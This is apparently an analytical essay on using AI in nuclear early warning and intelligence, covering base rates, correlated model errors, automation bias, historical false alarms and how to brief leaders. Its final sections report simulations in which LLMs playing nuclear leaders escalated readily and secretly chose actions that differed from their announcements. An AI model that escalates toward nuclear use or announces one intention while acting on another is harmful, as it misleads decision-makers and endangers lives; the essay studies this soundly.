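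An informant who recognised 95% of guilty ships and wrongly accused 1% of innocent ones would be just as likely to be wrong about a particular ship as an AI system with the same rates. This supports holding both to one standard of accuracy, since the base rate affects them equally.

Choosing the base rate is the hard part in practice. Nobody knows how many ships carry nuclear parts, and the rate depends on which ships one counts. It may be far higher among vessels from a known supplier bound for a country with a secret weapons programme than among all merchant ships. An analyst who can't defend one base rate should calculate the result for several, as in the table. If the action makes sense only at 1 in 10, she should have to show why that rate is believable.

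In a crisis the base rate of attack rises, which makes each alarm more credible. But rivals hold more exercises, move more launchers and jam more radars, so the false positive rate may rise too. An officer who adjusts only the base rate will be too ready to believe the alarm.

Analysts do not reliably handle such problems unaided, and a popular technique, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, may not help. Analysts using it list possible explanations and score each piece of evidence against them. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested the technique on 227 Canadian graduates and found no advantage over using no technique. Both groups changed their estimates too little in response to evidence. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which analysts using the technique were less likely to take account of base rates.

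Short training in counting cases, much like the steps above, looks more promising. In another experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, analysts judged the probabilities of two hypotheses in each of eight problems and then chose between them. Before training, only 53% always chose the hypothesis they had judged more likely. After training, 83% did. This measures whether their answers were consistent with each other, which is necessary for good judgement but doesn't guarantee it.

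### How grades become misleading

A test is too easy if its cases resemble the training data. Suppose engineers have 5,000 photographs of 20 missile bases and set aside a random fifth for testing. The training set will include other photographs of every base in the test, often taken on the same day with the same shadows. The model may have learnt to recognise those bases rather than missile launchers. A fairer test sets aside all the photographs from some bases and from later dates. Testers should also keep the cases secret, because a developer who sees them can tune the system to pass, even without meaning to.

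A grade should lapse whenever an agency updates a model, rewrites its standing instructions or changes the database it searches. Each grade should also have an expiry date, because even a model that hasn't changed needs retesting. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which machine-learning models became less accurate over time in 91% of cases as new data diverged from the training data. For example, a rival can make a grade unreliable by repainting its launchers.

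Fluent writing can also earn a report a better grade than it deserves. A service can test for this by giving half its graders a set of claims in rough notes and the other half the same claims in polished prose. If the polished version gets better grades, the graders are partly judging style. Reducing each report to a list of claims and sources before grading would remove much of the effect.

One AI system can grade thousands of another's outputs overnight. Some of the officials that Hughes and colleagues interviewed favoured using AI to challenge other models' conclusions, and this can catch mistakes. But the researchers also warn that errors can accumulate when one model works from another's output. Two models trained on similar text may share a misconception, in which case the grader will approve the error. Models can also favour their own writing, as Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and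 Shi Feng showed in 2024 with models that are now old.

People should therefore regrade a random sample of outputs, including ones the grading model approved. Suppose the model approves 950 of 1,000 translations and rejects 50. If linguists recheck only the 50, they will learn how often it rejects good work but nothing about the errors it let through. If they also recheck 200 of the approved translations and find serious errors in six, that would suggest that about 3% of all the approved translations, or nearly 30, have serious errors.

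## Keeping confirmations independent

Even a highly rated source is often wrong when it reports a rare threat, so officials look for a second report before they act. The second report adds little if a single mistake could have produced both, however different they look. If an informant, an imagery analyst and an AI system all point to an attack, a commander needs to know whether the analyst and the AI system already had the informant's report.

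### Two sensors that fail differently

Missile warning has a long-standing rule, dual phenomenology, that requires two kinds of sensor because each tends to make different mistakes. An infrared satellite can mistake sunlight on high cloud for a rocket's exhaust, but sunlight doesn't show up on radar. Radars can mistake objects that don't give off the heat of a launch for missiles. In October 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, and in October 1979 another generated a launch report from an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

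In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) report that between January 1979 and June 1980, command posts held 3,703 routine conferences to cross-check sensor readings, and 147 more about detections that might threaten North America. Four alarms went on to a higher-level conference. The falling rocket body caused one, a Soviet training launch with an unusual track caused another, and computer faults caused the other two.

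A 2011 US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) instruction, which newer rules may have replaced, sets out how officers should assess a warning. Hayes (2026) summarises the redacted text, which his institute obtained under freedom of information law, in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. The instruction divides the work into detection (picking out a launch from background noise), discrimination (deciding whether the launch threatens American interests) and notification (sending the result to command centres). Engineers can adjust how many false reports the system produces but can never eliminate them. NORAD's commander assesses attacks on North America. Regional commanders assess attacks in their own areas, and STRATCOM takes over if a regional command cannot. Hayes objects to the instruction's constant demand for "unambiguous" information, since real information is usually degraded.

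The instruction's sensor ratings show how hard it is to guarantee independence. The instruction rates a sensor system green if it covers at least 75% of a defined threat area, so a green radar network may still not cover up to a quarter of that area. A radar's failure to detect missiles is evidence against an attack only if the radar could have detected them.

Regional warning also follows looser rules. Short-range missiles arrive so quickly that regional commanders have chosen "assured" warning, which means reporting at once and accepting more false reports. The same infrared satellites supply both the regional and strategic networks, so an alarm from each may look like two confirmations when one satellite produced both.

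The regional network rates an area green only if two infrared satellites can see all of it from different angles. This helps against glare, which usually reaches only one of them, but not against a large fire or a bug in the software that processes both satellites' data. Two sources can be independent for one cause of error and not for another, so a checker has to ask what could have caused errors in both.

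### The checks that worked in 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the usual explanation, a misloaded training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified documents, calls this a distortion. Software that simulated an attack was running in a test of NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live display. NORAD could not reproduce the failure.

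The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. A memorandum to President Carter, also published by the National Security Archive, explains that the system automatically sent such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The screens would have agreed because one computer had supplied them all, so a useful check had to bypass that computer. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that within minutes officers reviewed the raw satellite data and contacted the radar stations, neither of which showed an attack.

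At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. The false warning came from a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD constantly tested the lines by sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos.

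Hart and Goldwater record that officers disbelieved the display because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and different command posts saw different numbers. A talking paper in the National Security Archive reports that the displays also differed when the fault recurred on 6 June. Comparing screens helped in 1980 because the chip corrupted each message differently, but it had been useless in 1979 because the error occurred before the messages went out.

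SAC could also check the sensors itself, because it received data from the satellites and coastal radars directly as well as through NORAD. But its duty officer had orders to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. After the incident, SAC told him to compare the two feeds first under most conditions. NORAD also installed a display showing what it was sending to other command posts, which it had previously been unable to see.

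Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, recounted that an aide woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning with a report of about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to raise the number to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to phone Carter, the aide called again to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, though the hour and the repeated twos in 2,200 would fit June 1980 better.

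On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite system showed one American missile launch and then four more, and its computer rated the warning highly reliable. The five alarms did not independently confirm one another, because they all came from one satellite that had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov, the duty officer, had no second sensor to consult in time, because Soviet radars could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon minutes later. His independent check was his belief that a real first strike would be larger. The radars later detected no missiles, which confirmed his judgement.

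Petrov's reasoning could not share the satellite's fault, but it was a much weaker check than a radar because an attacker might have fired a few missiles first to destroy the Soviet leadership or its communications. Hart and Goldwater raised a related worry about June 1980, when the crews quickly recognised false data. The senators doubted whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data.

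### RYAN and the demand for indicators

Human sources can also share an error without copying one another. In 1981 the Soviet intelligence services began a programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, to detect Western preparations for a surprise strike. Moscow gave its officers abroad lists of indicators to watch and report on regularly, such as lit windows in government ministries at night, the movements of senior officials and blood drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later published some of the instructions, which included tracking the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are not paid.

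Gordievsky said that most of his colleagues in London didn't expect an attack. They reported alarming signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them and an officer with nothing to report looked idle. Moscow treated the reports as evidence and asked for more.

Suppose officers in London, Bonn and Washington each reported lit windows. They saw three different buildings and did not consult each other, so their reports looked independent. But they were working from the same questionnaire, which asked about signs of war much more than signs of peace, and they had the same incentive to find something. Their agreement showed what Moscow wanted to know at least as much as what NATO was doing. (A lit window may only mean that the cleaners are in.)

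Moscow fed the reports into a computerised assessment of the risk of attack. A 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, describes a KGB computer model with about 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data. The model calculated Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. KGB specialists considered the Soviet Union safe at 60% or more, and by 1984 the figure had fallen to 45%. The released record does not show how much the officers' indicators affected this number. But a program that adds up weighted reports will count one cause several times unless someone has recorded which reports share that cause.

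Historians disagree about how much RYAN, the Soviet program to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, frightened Soviet leaders. Some participants discounted it, including Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service and thought it a waste of time. Officials using an LLM could repeat RYAN's mistake of looking mainly for signs of an attack, and do so much faster. If they ask it to search ten thousand documents for such signs, it will probably return some. They should also ask for evidence of normal activity and for the number of documents that contained neither.

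### A second flag on the ship

The hypothetical AI system in the ship example flags 95% of ships that carry nuclear parts and 1% of ships that don't. If one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear parts, a flagged ship has only about a 0.9% chance of carrying them. Suppose a second system with the same error rates uses separate evidence, such as port photographs instead of cargo lists, and flags the same ship.

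- The one guilty ship produces 0.9025 double flags on average (0.95 × 0.95).
- The 9,999 innocent ships produce about one (9,999 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9999).
- The ship is therefore guilty with a probability of 0.9025 ÷ (0.9025 + 0.9999), or about 47%.

Now suppose that the second system repeats the first one's verdict half the time and judges for itself otherwise.

- If the first system has flagged a guilty ship, the second flags it with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975. The guilty ship produces 0.95 × 0.975, or about 0.93 double flags.
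- If the first system has flagged an innocent ship, the second flags it with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505. The 99.99 innocent ships that the first system flagged produce about 50.5 double flags.
- The ship is guilty with a probability of 0.93 ÷ (0.93 + 50.5), or about 1.8%.

The first system's false alarms were the problem, and a system that copies half its verdicts lets half of them through. Much rarer copying does nearly as much harm:

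| How often the second system copies the first | Chance that a twice-flagged ship is guilty |
|---|---|
| Never | 47% |
| 1% of the time | 31% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 1.8% |
| Always | 0.9% |

An auditor who checks only how often the systems agree overall could easily miss copying between them. Two independent systems would agree on about 98.0% of innocent ships, because both clear nearly all of them. If one system copies the other in 5% of cases, the figure rises only to 98.1%. To detect the copying, the auditor has to count how many false alarms the systems share.

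Two systems can make the same errors without being connected. If both tend to flag innocent ships carrying industrial pumps, their false alarms will coincide just as if one system had copied the other. Requiring both systems to flag a ship also lets more guilty ships escape, about 10% instead of 5%, even when the systems are fully independent.

### How AI removes independence unseen

Two agencies may buy products with different names that run on the same model. Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared one model from Google with one from the company Writer. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. Unrelated developers also train on overlapping text, so their models can share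 misconceptions.

AI can weaken dual phenomenology in a similar way. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine data from several sensors to reduce false alarms and confirm threats faster. Suppose the software uses an infrared detection to decide where to search the radar data, and lowers its threshold there. It may then count a faint echo that it would normally ignore as a missile track. This is a sensible way to find real missiles, but the radar no longer independently confirms the infrared detection. The software should also record what it finds when it processes each sensor's data alone.

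Written intelligence has an older problem called circular reporting, in which one claim returns through several channels and readers count it as several confirmations. For example, an informant reports hearing from a driver that the driver's brigade might be sent out. An LLM summarises the report, and the summary goes into a database. An analyst's search tool then retrieves both the report and the summary, and another LLM writes that "two reports indicate" a deployment. An allied service receives this assessment, rewrites it and sends it back as its own. Within a week, a search finds four documents from two countries, all based on what one driver said.

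People mistook repeated reports from one source for independent confirmation long before AI, but repeated phrases often revealed the mistake. An LLM rewords the claim each time, which removes that clue. Missile-warning engineers had an easier version of the problem. Sensor messages travel over two communication links at once so that at least one copy gets through, and Hayes describes software that deletes the second copy. A computer can recognise an exact duplicate but can't reliably tell that two differently worded paragraphs come from the same conversation.

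Agencies could attach a code to each original observation and keep that code with every summary and translation of it. A random code would show which documents share an origin without identifying the informant. Readers would then count origins instead of documents. Search tools could also leave out AI summaries unless an analyst asks for them.

The human check loses its independence if the analyst sees the AI's answer first, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This tendency is called automation bias, and experience only partly protects against it. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group was right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures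 were about 82% and 45%. Intelligence analysts may behave differently, but an agency can easily avoid the risk by recording the analyst's answer before showing her the AI's.

### How often AI models fail together

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. He then estimated how many fully independent judges would carry the same information. The formula is

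effective votes = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The correlation in the main test was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases.

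Choosing one model from each developer did not help, and the most correlated pair came from different companies, Anthropic and Google. Having the models write out their reasoning made their errors more alike. Newer models have since replaced these, but better accuracy may not solve the problem, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to have more correlated errors.

Human judges were not fully independent either. Kohli estimated that ten of them were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The true number is probably lower, because he defined the correct answer as the one most people gave, so a misconception that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

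*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on a specialised subject. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the share that the pairwise correlations predicted. The estimate is based on only 17 problems, and a few faulty answer keys would produce the same effect.

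An obvious way to make AI confirmations more independent is to pair models from different families. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this with 15 models from five families, using readings of the models' internal activity as well as their written answers. With one type of reading, pairing across families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

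Their formula shows why the gain is small. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, the share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

In the ship example, both rates are 1%. With a correlation of 0.26, about 27 innocent ships would be flagged twice instead of one, and a twice-flagged ship would have about a 3% probability of being guilty. With a correlation of 0.36, that probability would be about 2.4%. Nobody has measured these correlations for ships or missile bases, but they would have to be far lower than in these experiments for the probability to be close to 47%.

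Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test for shared errors that works before anyone knows the truth. An agency could ask two models, in separate conversations, whether a convoy has left its base and whether it is still there. Exactly one answer should be yes, so if both models say yes to both questions, they share an error. The test gives only a minimum count of shared errors. If both models wrongly say that the convoy has left and deny that it is still there, the test can't distinguish them from two models that are right.

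### Separate teams, one picture or no AI

An intelligence service could have human and AI teams work in parallel, without seeing each other's drafts, and compare results only at the end. The human team would read original documents and photographs. This arrangement preserves the most independence, and a disagreement shows officials where to look, as the conflicting displays did in 1980. Hart and Goldwater favoured a similar separation between commands, with the officers who judge whether an attack is under way kept separate from those who would respond to it.

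The main drawback of separate teams is that they need more staff. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, so a human team with six posts needs about 30. Comparing the teams' findings also takes extra time, and the result can't be ready before the slower team finishes. The service also needs a rule for handling disagreements, or the teams will be under pressure to compromise.

To test this design, an exercise director could plant a mistranslation in the AI team's material and leave the original recording available to the human team. If both teams repeat the error, the human team has been relying on the AI's translation. The director should also collect both teams' answers before they meet. If one team usually adopts the other's answer within minutes, whatever the evidence, the service isn't getting independent confirmation.

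Another design combines everything into one fused picture and labels each item with its origin. It can find threats that separate teams would miss. Suppose a faint heat reading and a faint radar echo are each ten times more likely if there has been a launch than if there hasn't. Either one alone might not trigger an alarm, but if their errors are independent, the two together are a hundred times more likely if there has been a launch. Fusion is also fast and needs fewer analysts than parallel teams do. Most of the cost is in building the software and maintaining the labels. But one fault can reach every screen, as in November 1979.

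An exercise to test this design would release one false report through several channels and ask officers how many independent origins support the claim. The correct answer is one, and the exercise director would then withdraw the report. If the intelligence picture still shows the threat, even with slightly lower confidence, copies of the report remain in it under other names.

A service could also ban AI from nuclear-relevant analysis. The rule is easy to state, prevents new errors of the kind behind the Chinese ship report, and keeps analysts in practice. It also avoids relying on models whose shared errors nobody has measured on nuclear intelligence. But people would have to read the intercepts themselves. At five minutes each, a first reading of 10,000 intercepts takes 833 hours, or a week's work for 21 people. Some intercepts would wait or go unread, and one of them might contain a true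 warning. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because ordinary military reports written with AI can reach nuclear planners later.

An exercise would therefore need to test for two failures. Auditors would trace a sample of the evidence back to its origin to see whether AI had shaped any of it. The director would also hide a genuine warning of the simulated attack in a realistic week's worth of intelligence and time how long analysts took to find it. If they found it only after the attack, the ban would have done more harm than good.

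The director should set the pass mark for any of these exercises beforehand, as STRATCOM already does for equipment. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes how STRATCOM grades a radio link to missile launch sites green at 99% connectivity and red below 96%. Hayes notes that STRATCOM's methods for assessing AI reliability remain opaque. One exercise also proves little, because a team that caught all of 20 planted errors could still have a true miss rate as high as 14%.

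A total ban on AI would give up too much in strategic warning, where translation and search are the tasks AI does best and people can most easily check. Full parallel teams would be too expensive to run on every subject. A service could use a fused picture for daily work and keep a small human team for the few claims on which a nuclear judgement depends. That team would start from the original evidence and record its answer before seeing any AI output. The team would usually be too slow to check a missile alarm, so officers would still depend on infrared and radar verdicts that the software had recorded separately before combining them.

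## Presenting the evidence to a leader who has minutes

Marks, grades and independent checks improve a decision only if the leader can understand the results in time to act on them. In 1957 the United States and Canada completed the Distant Early Warning Line, 57 Arctic radar stations that watched for Soviet bombers, which would have taken hours to arrive. By then the Soviet Union had developed a missile that the new radars could not detect and that could reach the United States in less than 30 minutes. Cortino and Murphy, who recount this history, expect hypersonic glide missiles such as Russia's Avangard to leave leaders even less time.

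### From launch to impact

For an attack with land-based missiles, Cortino and Murphy give the order of events and the total flight time, but few exact times in between. The table uses round numbers for the missing times.

| Minutes after liftoff | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles | Sourced as "within minutes" |
| 3–8 | Officers compare readings and judge the alarm | Assumed |
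| 8–10 | Staff connect the leader and advisers on a secure line | Assumed |
| From about 10 | Radars begin to track the missiles | Order sourced, minute assumed |
| 10–18 | The leader hears the briefing and decides | The time left over |
| 18–28 | Crews receive the order, verify it and launch | Assumed |
| Just under 30 | Warheads arrive | Sourced |

On these assumptions the leader has eight minutes. If the briefing takes two of them and the discussion of responses takes four, two minutes remain for all questions about the evidence. Robert Gates wrote that Brzezinski put the president's decision time lower, at three to seven minutes, and Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast might arrive in half the time, which would leave the leader no time.

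The deadline matters only under launch on warning. A leader who trusts the submarines to survive an attack can wait for radar data, or even for the first explosion, before deciding whether to retaliate.

Nobody can retranslate an intercept in two minutes. At best, an officer can read out an answer prepared earlier, so most of the checking has to happen in the days before an alarm. In a week-long crisis, linguists and imagery analysts have time to recheck the evidence, and a human team can finish its own assessment. The leader can also send a report back with questions.

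Staff could use those days to keep a one-page list of the judgements that would affect how officers read an alarm. Each entry would show what AI did, who checked it and when. If a linguist finds on Wednesday that the informant in the missile force said only that units "might" deploy, the officers who face an ambiguous radar track on Friday will no longer be expecting a deployment.

### Automation bias and its opposite

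Automation bias includes two kinds of mistake. People make an error of commission when they follow automated advice that is wrong, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

Both faults have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes how American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people in two accidents in 2003. Faulty automated identification and a habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings were partly to blame. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane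 as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Better machines can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If a warning system works perfectly for ten years, its operators may stop checking whether it is right.

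Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people follow such advice in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

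Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, and did so more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI encourages people to rely on it too much. But these figures measure influence more directly than error, because half of the advice was correct and participants who changed their answers were often right to do so.

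In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the survey participants 9% of the time. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjustment for differences such as practice scores.

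The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when an adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the public sample. In this experiment "tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others, so the cadets' preference for them, though it seems sensible, did not reflect any difference in accuracy, and a false grade would have swayed them as easily as a true one.

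The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, a figure that may be too high. According to the paper, the analysis covered rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the reported total of 1,592 rounds is close to the 1,560 (702 × 5 × 4/9) expected if the researchers had counted every easy round with AI advice. Some people who appear to have rejected good advice may already have had the right answer.

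West Point's training may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment can't establish this because the groups differed in other ways. The cadets volunteered, did far better at the task during practice (77% correct against the public's 52%), and took the test three years later. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, which matter a great deal in missile warning.

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) describes a survey experiment he ran in October 2023 with more senior officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a mix of technical, operational and oversight considerations. The experiment measured what they said they would trust, and they might behave differently when a system gives them wrong advice.

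None of these experiments tested a head of government. A president hears a judgement that several officials have already filtered, from advisers whose habits and loyalties the president knows, rather than inspecting wing tips alone at a screen. This may add protection, or it may mean that one officer's automation bias reaches the president as a confident human opinion. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, argue that leaders may defer to AI because its fluent output resembles reasoned judgement, and because its advice offers a way to avoid responsibility for starting a war. Their argument is plausible, but it isn't experimental evidence. The British officials in the election-security exercise showed the opposite tendency.

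### What the leader should see

An officer speaking at about 150 words a minute can say about 300 words in a two-minute briefing. The officer could say: "Infrared satellites report forty launches. Radars cannot see the area yet. An AI model trained on simulated attacks rates this as an attack." These 23 words take about nine seconds. From them, the leader learns that one kind of sensor has detected missiles, that a second kind cannot yet confirm the detection, and that the AI model was not trained on real attacks.

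The simplest layout for written intelligence puts human-produced evidence in one column and AI-derived evidence in another. Readers may treat the two columns as independent support for a claim, even if the AI system summarised the same informant the analyst quotes. The page therefore also needs to show how many independent sources support each claim. A merged assessment is quicker to read but can hide a disagreement between the two kinds of evidence.

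A better compromise for a hurried leader is to give one headline judgement twice, with and without the AI-derived evidence. Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack this week at 1% before considering any new reports. The human-produced reports are 20 times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. The AI-derived reports, which have independent origins, are 10 times as likely.

- The starting odds are 0.01 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.0101.
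- With the human-produced reports they become 0.0101 × 20 = 0.202, a probability of about 17%.
- With the AI-derived reports as well they become 0.202 × 10 = 2.02, a probability of about 67%.

A leader who sees only "67%" on the page can't tell how much that figure depends on AI. If the page reads "67%, or 17% without the AI-derived reports", the leader can see that checking those reports is the most urgent task. If the two figures are 67% and 64%, the leader can spend the time on something else.

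Analysts have long disagreed about whether to express probabilities as numbers. Words are easy to say but vague, as the Army captains' differing readings of "fairly reliable" showed. Critics usually object that numbers sound more scientific than they are and may encourage rash action. In 2017 Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this objection in survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But numbers made people more overconfident when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves.

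In a spoken briefing, it is probably best to give a range with a word attached, such as "likely, 55–80%", and explain the reason for the range. In 2011 advisers gave President Obama estimates from around 40% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was in a particular house in Pakistan, and he concluded that the odds were about even. A leader who hears such a spread needs to know whether the advisers have different evidence or read the same evidence differently. If one of the figures came from a model, the briefer should also say whether anyone has tested the model's calibration on similar questions.

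The briefing should also state the strongest evidence against its conclusion in one sentence that someone can check, such as "The rival's bombers have not moved," rather than a vague caveat like "some uncertainty remains." Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs against automation bias prompt people to question an output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. One contrary fact is therefore more useful to a leader with eight minutes than an account of how the model works.

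### Decisions that need other evidence

Officials can agree in peacetime on what AI-derived evidence may justify by itself. The limits should depend on how hard a step is to reverse and how a rival would read it:

| Step | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Photograph a base again or wake an adviser | AI-derived evidence alone is enough |
| Raise the alert level of nuclear forces | Independent evidence that no AI system has shaped |
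| Board a rival's ship or strike its forces | The same, and a person has read the original evidence |
| Use nuclear weapons | Never AI-derived evidence alone, however confident the system is |
| Dismiss an alarm from other sensors | Never AI-derived evidence alone |

The last row guards against errors of omission. Without it, a state could forbid AI systems from starting a war but still let one persuade officers to ignore a real attack.

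Such rules depend on how "AI-derived" is defined. If trained classifiers someday label both the infrared and the radar data, every missile alarm will be AI-derived, and the rules could block them all, including true ones. The warning system would need to keep a second way to assess the data without trained classifiers, such as fixed-threshold software or officers who can read the raw data, as they did in 1979. Two classifiers should not meet the requirement by themselves, even if they use different sensors.

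The American commitment to human control is too general to settle these points. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, quotes the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States promised to keep a person involved in every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. "Informing" plausibly includes intelligence, but the commitment doesn't specify what the person has to check. An internal rule also can't reliably stop an American president, who has sole authority to order a nuclear strike, but it can bind the staff, for example by forbidding them to call an attack "confirmed" when only AI-derived evidence supports it.

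### Why the report should not recommend an action

Some officials would like AI to propose responses as well as assess threats. Vaddi suggests in ChinaTalk that it could point out which targets matter less to the president's objective and which ones other weapons have already destroyed. Staff can check the facts, such as whether a target still exists. But a recommendation to strike also depends on how many deaths a leader would accept to achieve a political aim, which no sensor can measure. If a report combines facts with a recommendation, a leader who trusts the facts may accept the recommendation without noticing that it also depends on a judgment about acceptable deaths.

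In simulations, models' choices can change with a deadline, which is a second reason to leave recommendations out. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three LLMs (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one.

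At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in its four games without a deadline and lost them all. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, and its median peak rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. It reached 1,000 twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a less extreme choice.

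The game's rules explain some of this behaviour. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game, so a model that escalated may have been playing well. The scenarios with deadlines also differed from the others in content, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of time. Payne acknowledges this and warns that 21 games are too few to establish every finding. Even so, a staff that tests a model on calm, open-ended questions should not assume the model will give the same advice when it is told missiles will land in 15 minutes.

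*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of simpler tests. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences about the danger. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order. The escalation prompts offered five choices: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

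A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. An officer who asked only once would not know that the next answer might differ. Models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased DeepSeek's rate by 8.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 4.2.

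The benchmark has no correct answers and no human comparison, and five experts might disagree as often as the models did. The models also ran at a setting that allows random variation. A less random setting would probably make the answers more consistent but not better. Gemini, for example, was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often. Some differences between countries may reflect their real doctrines.

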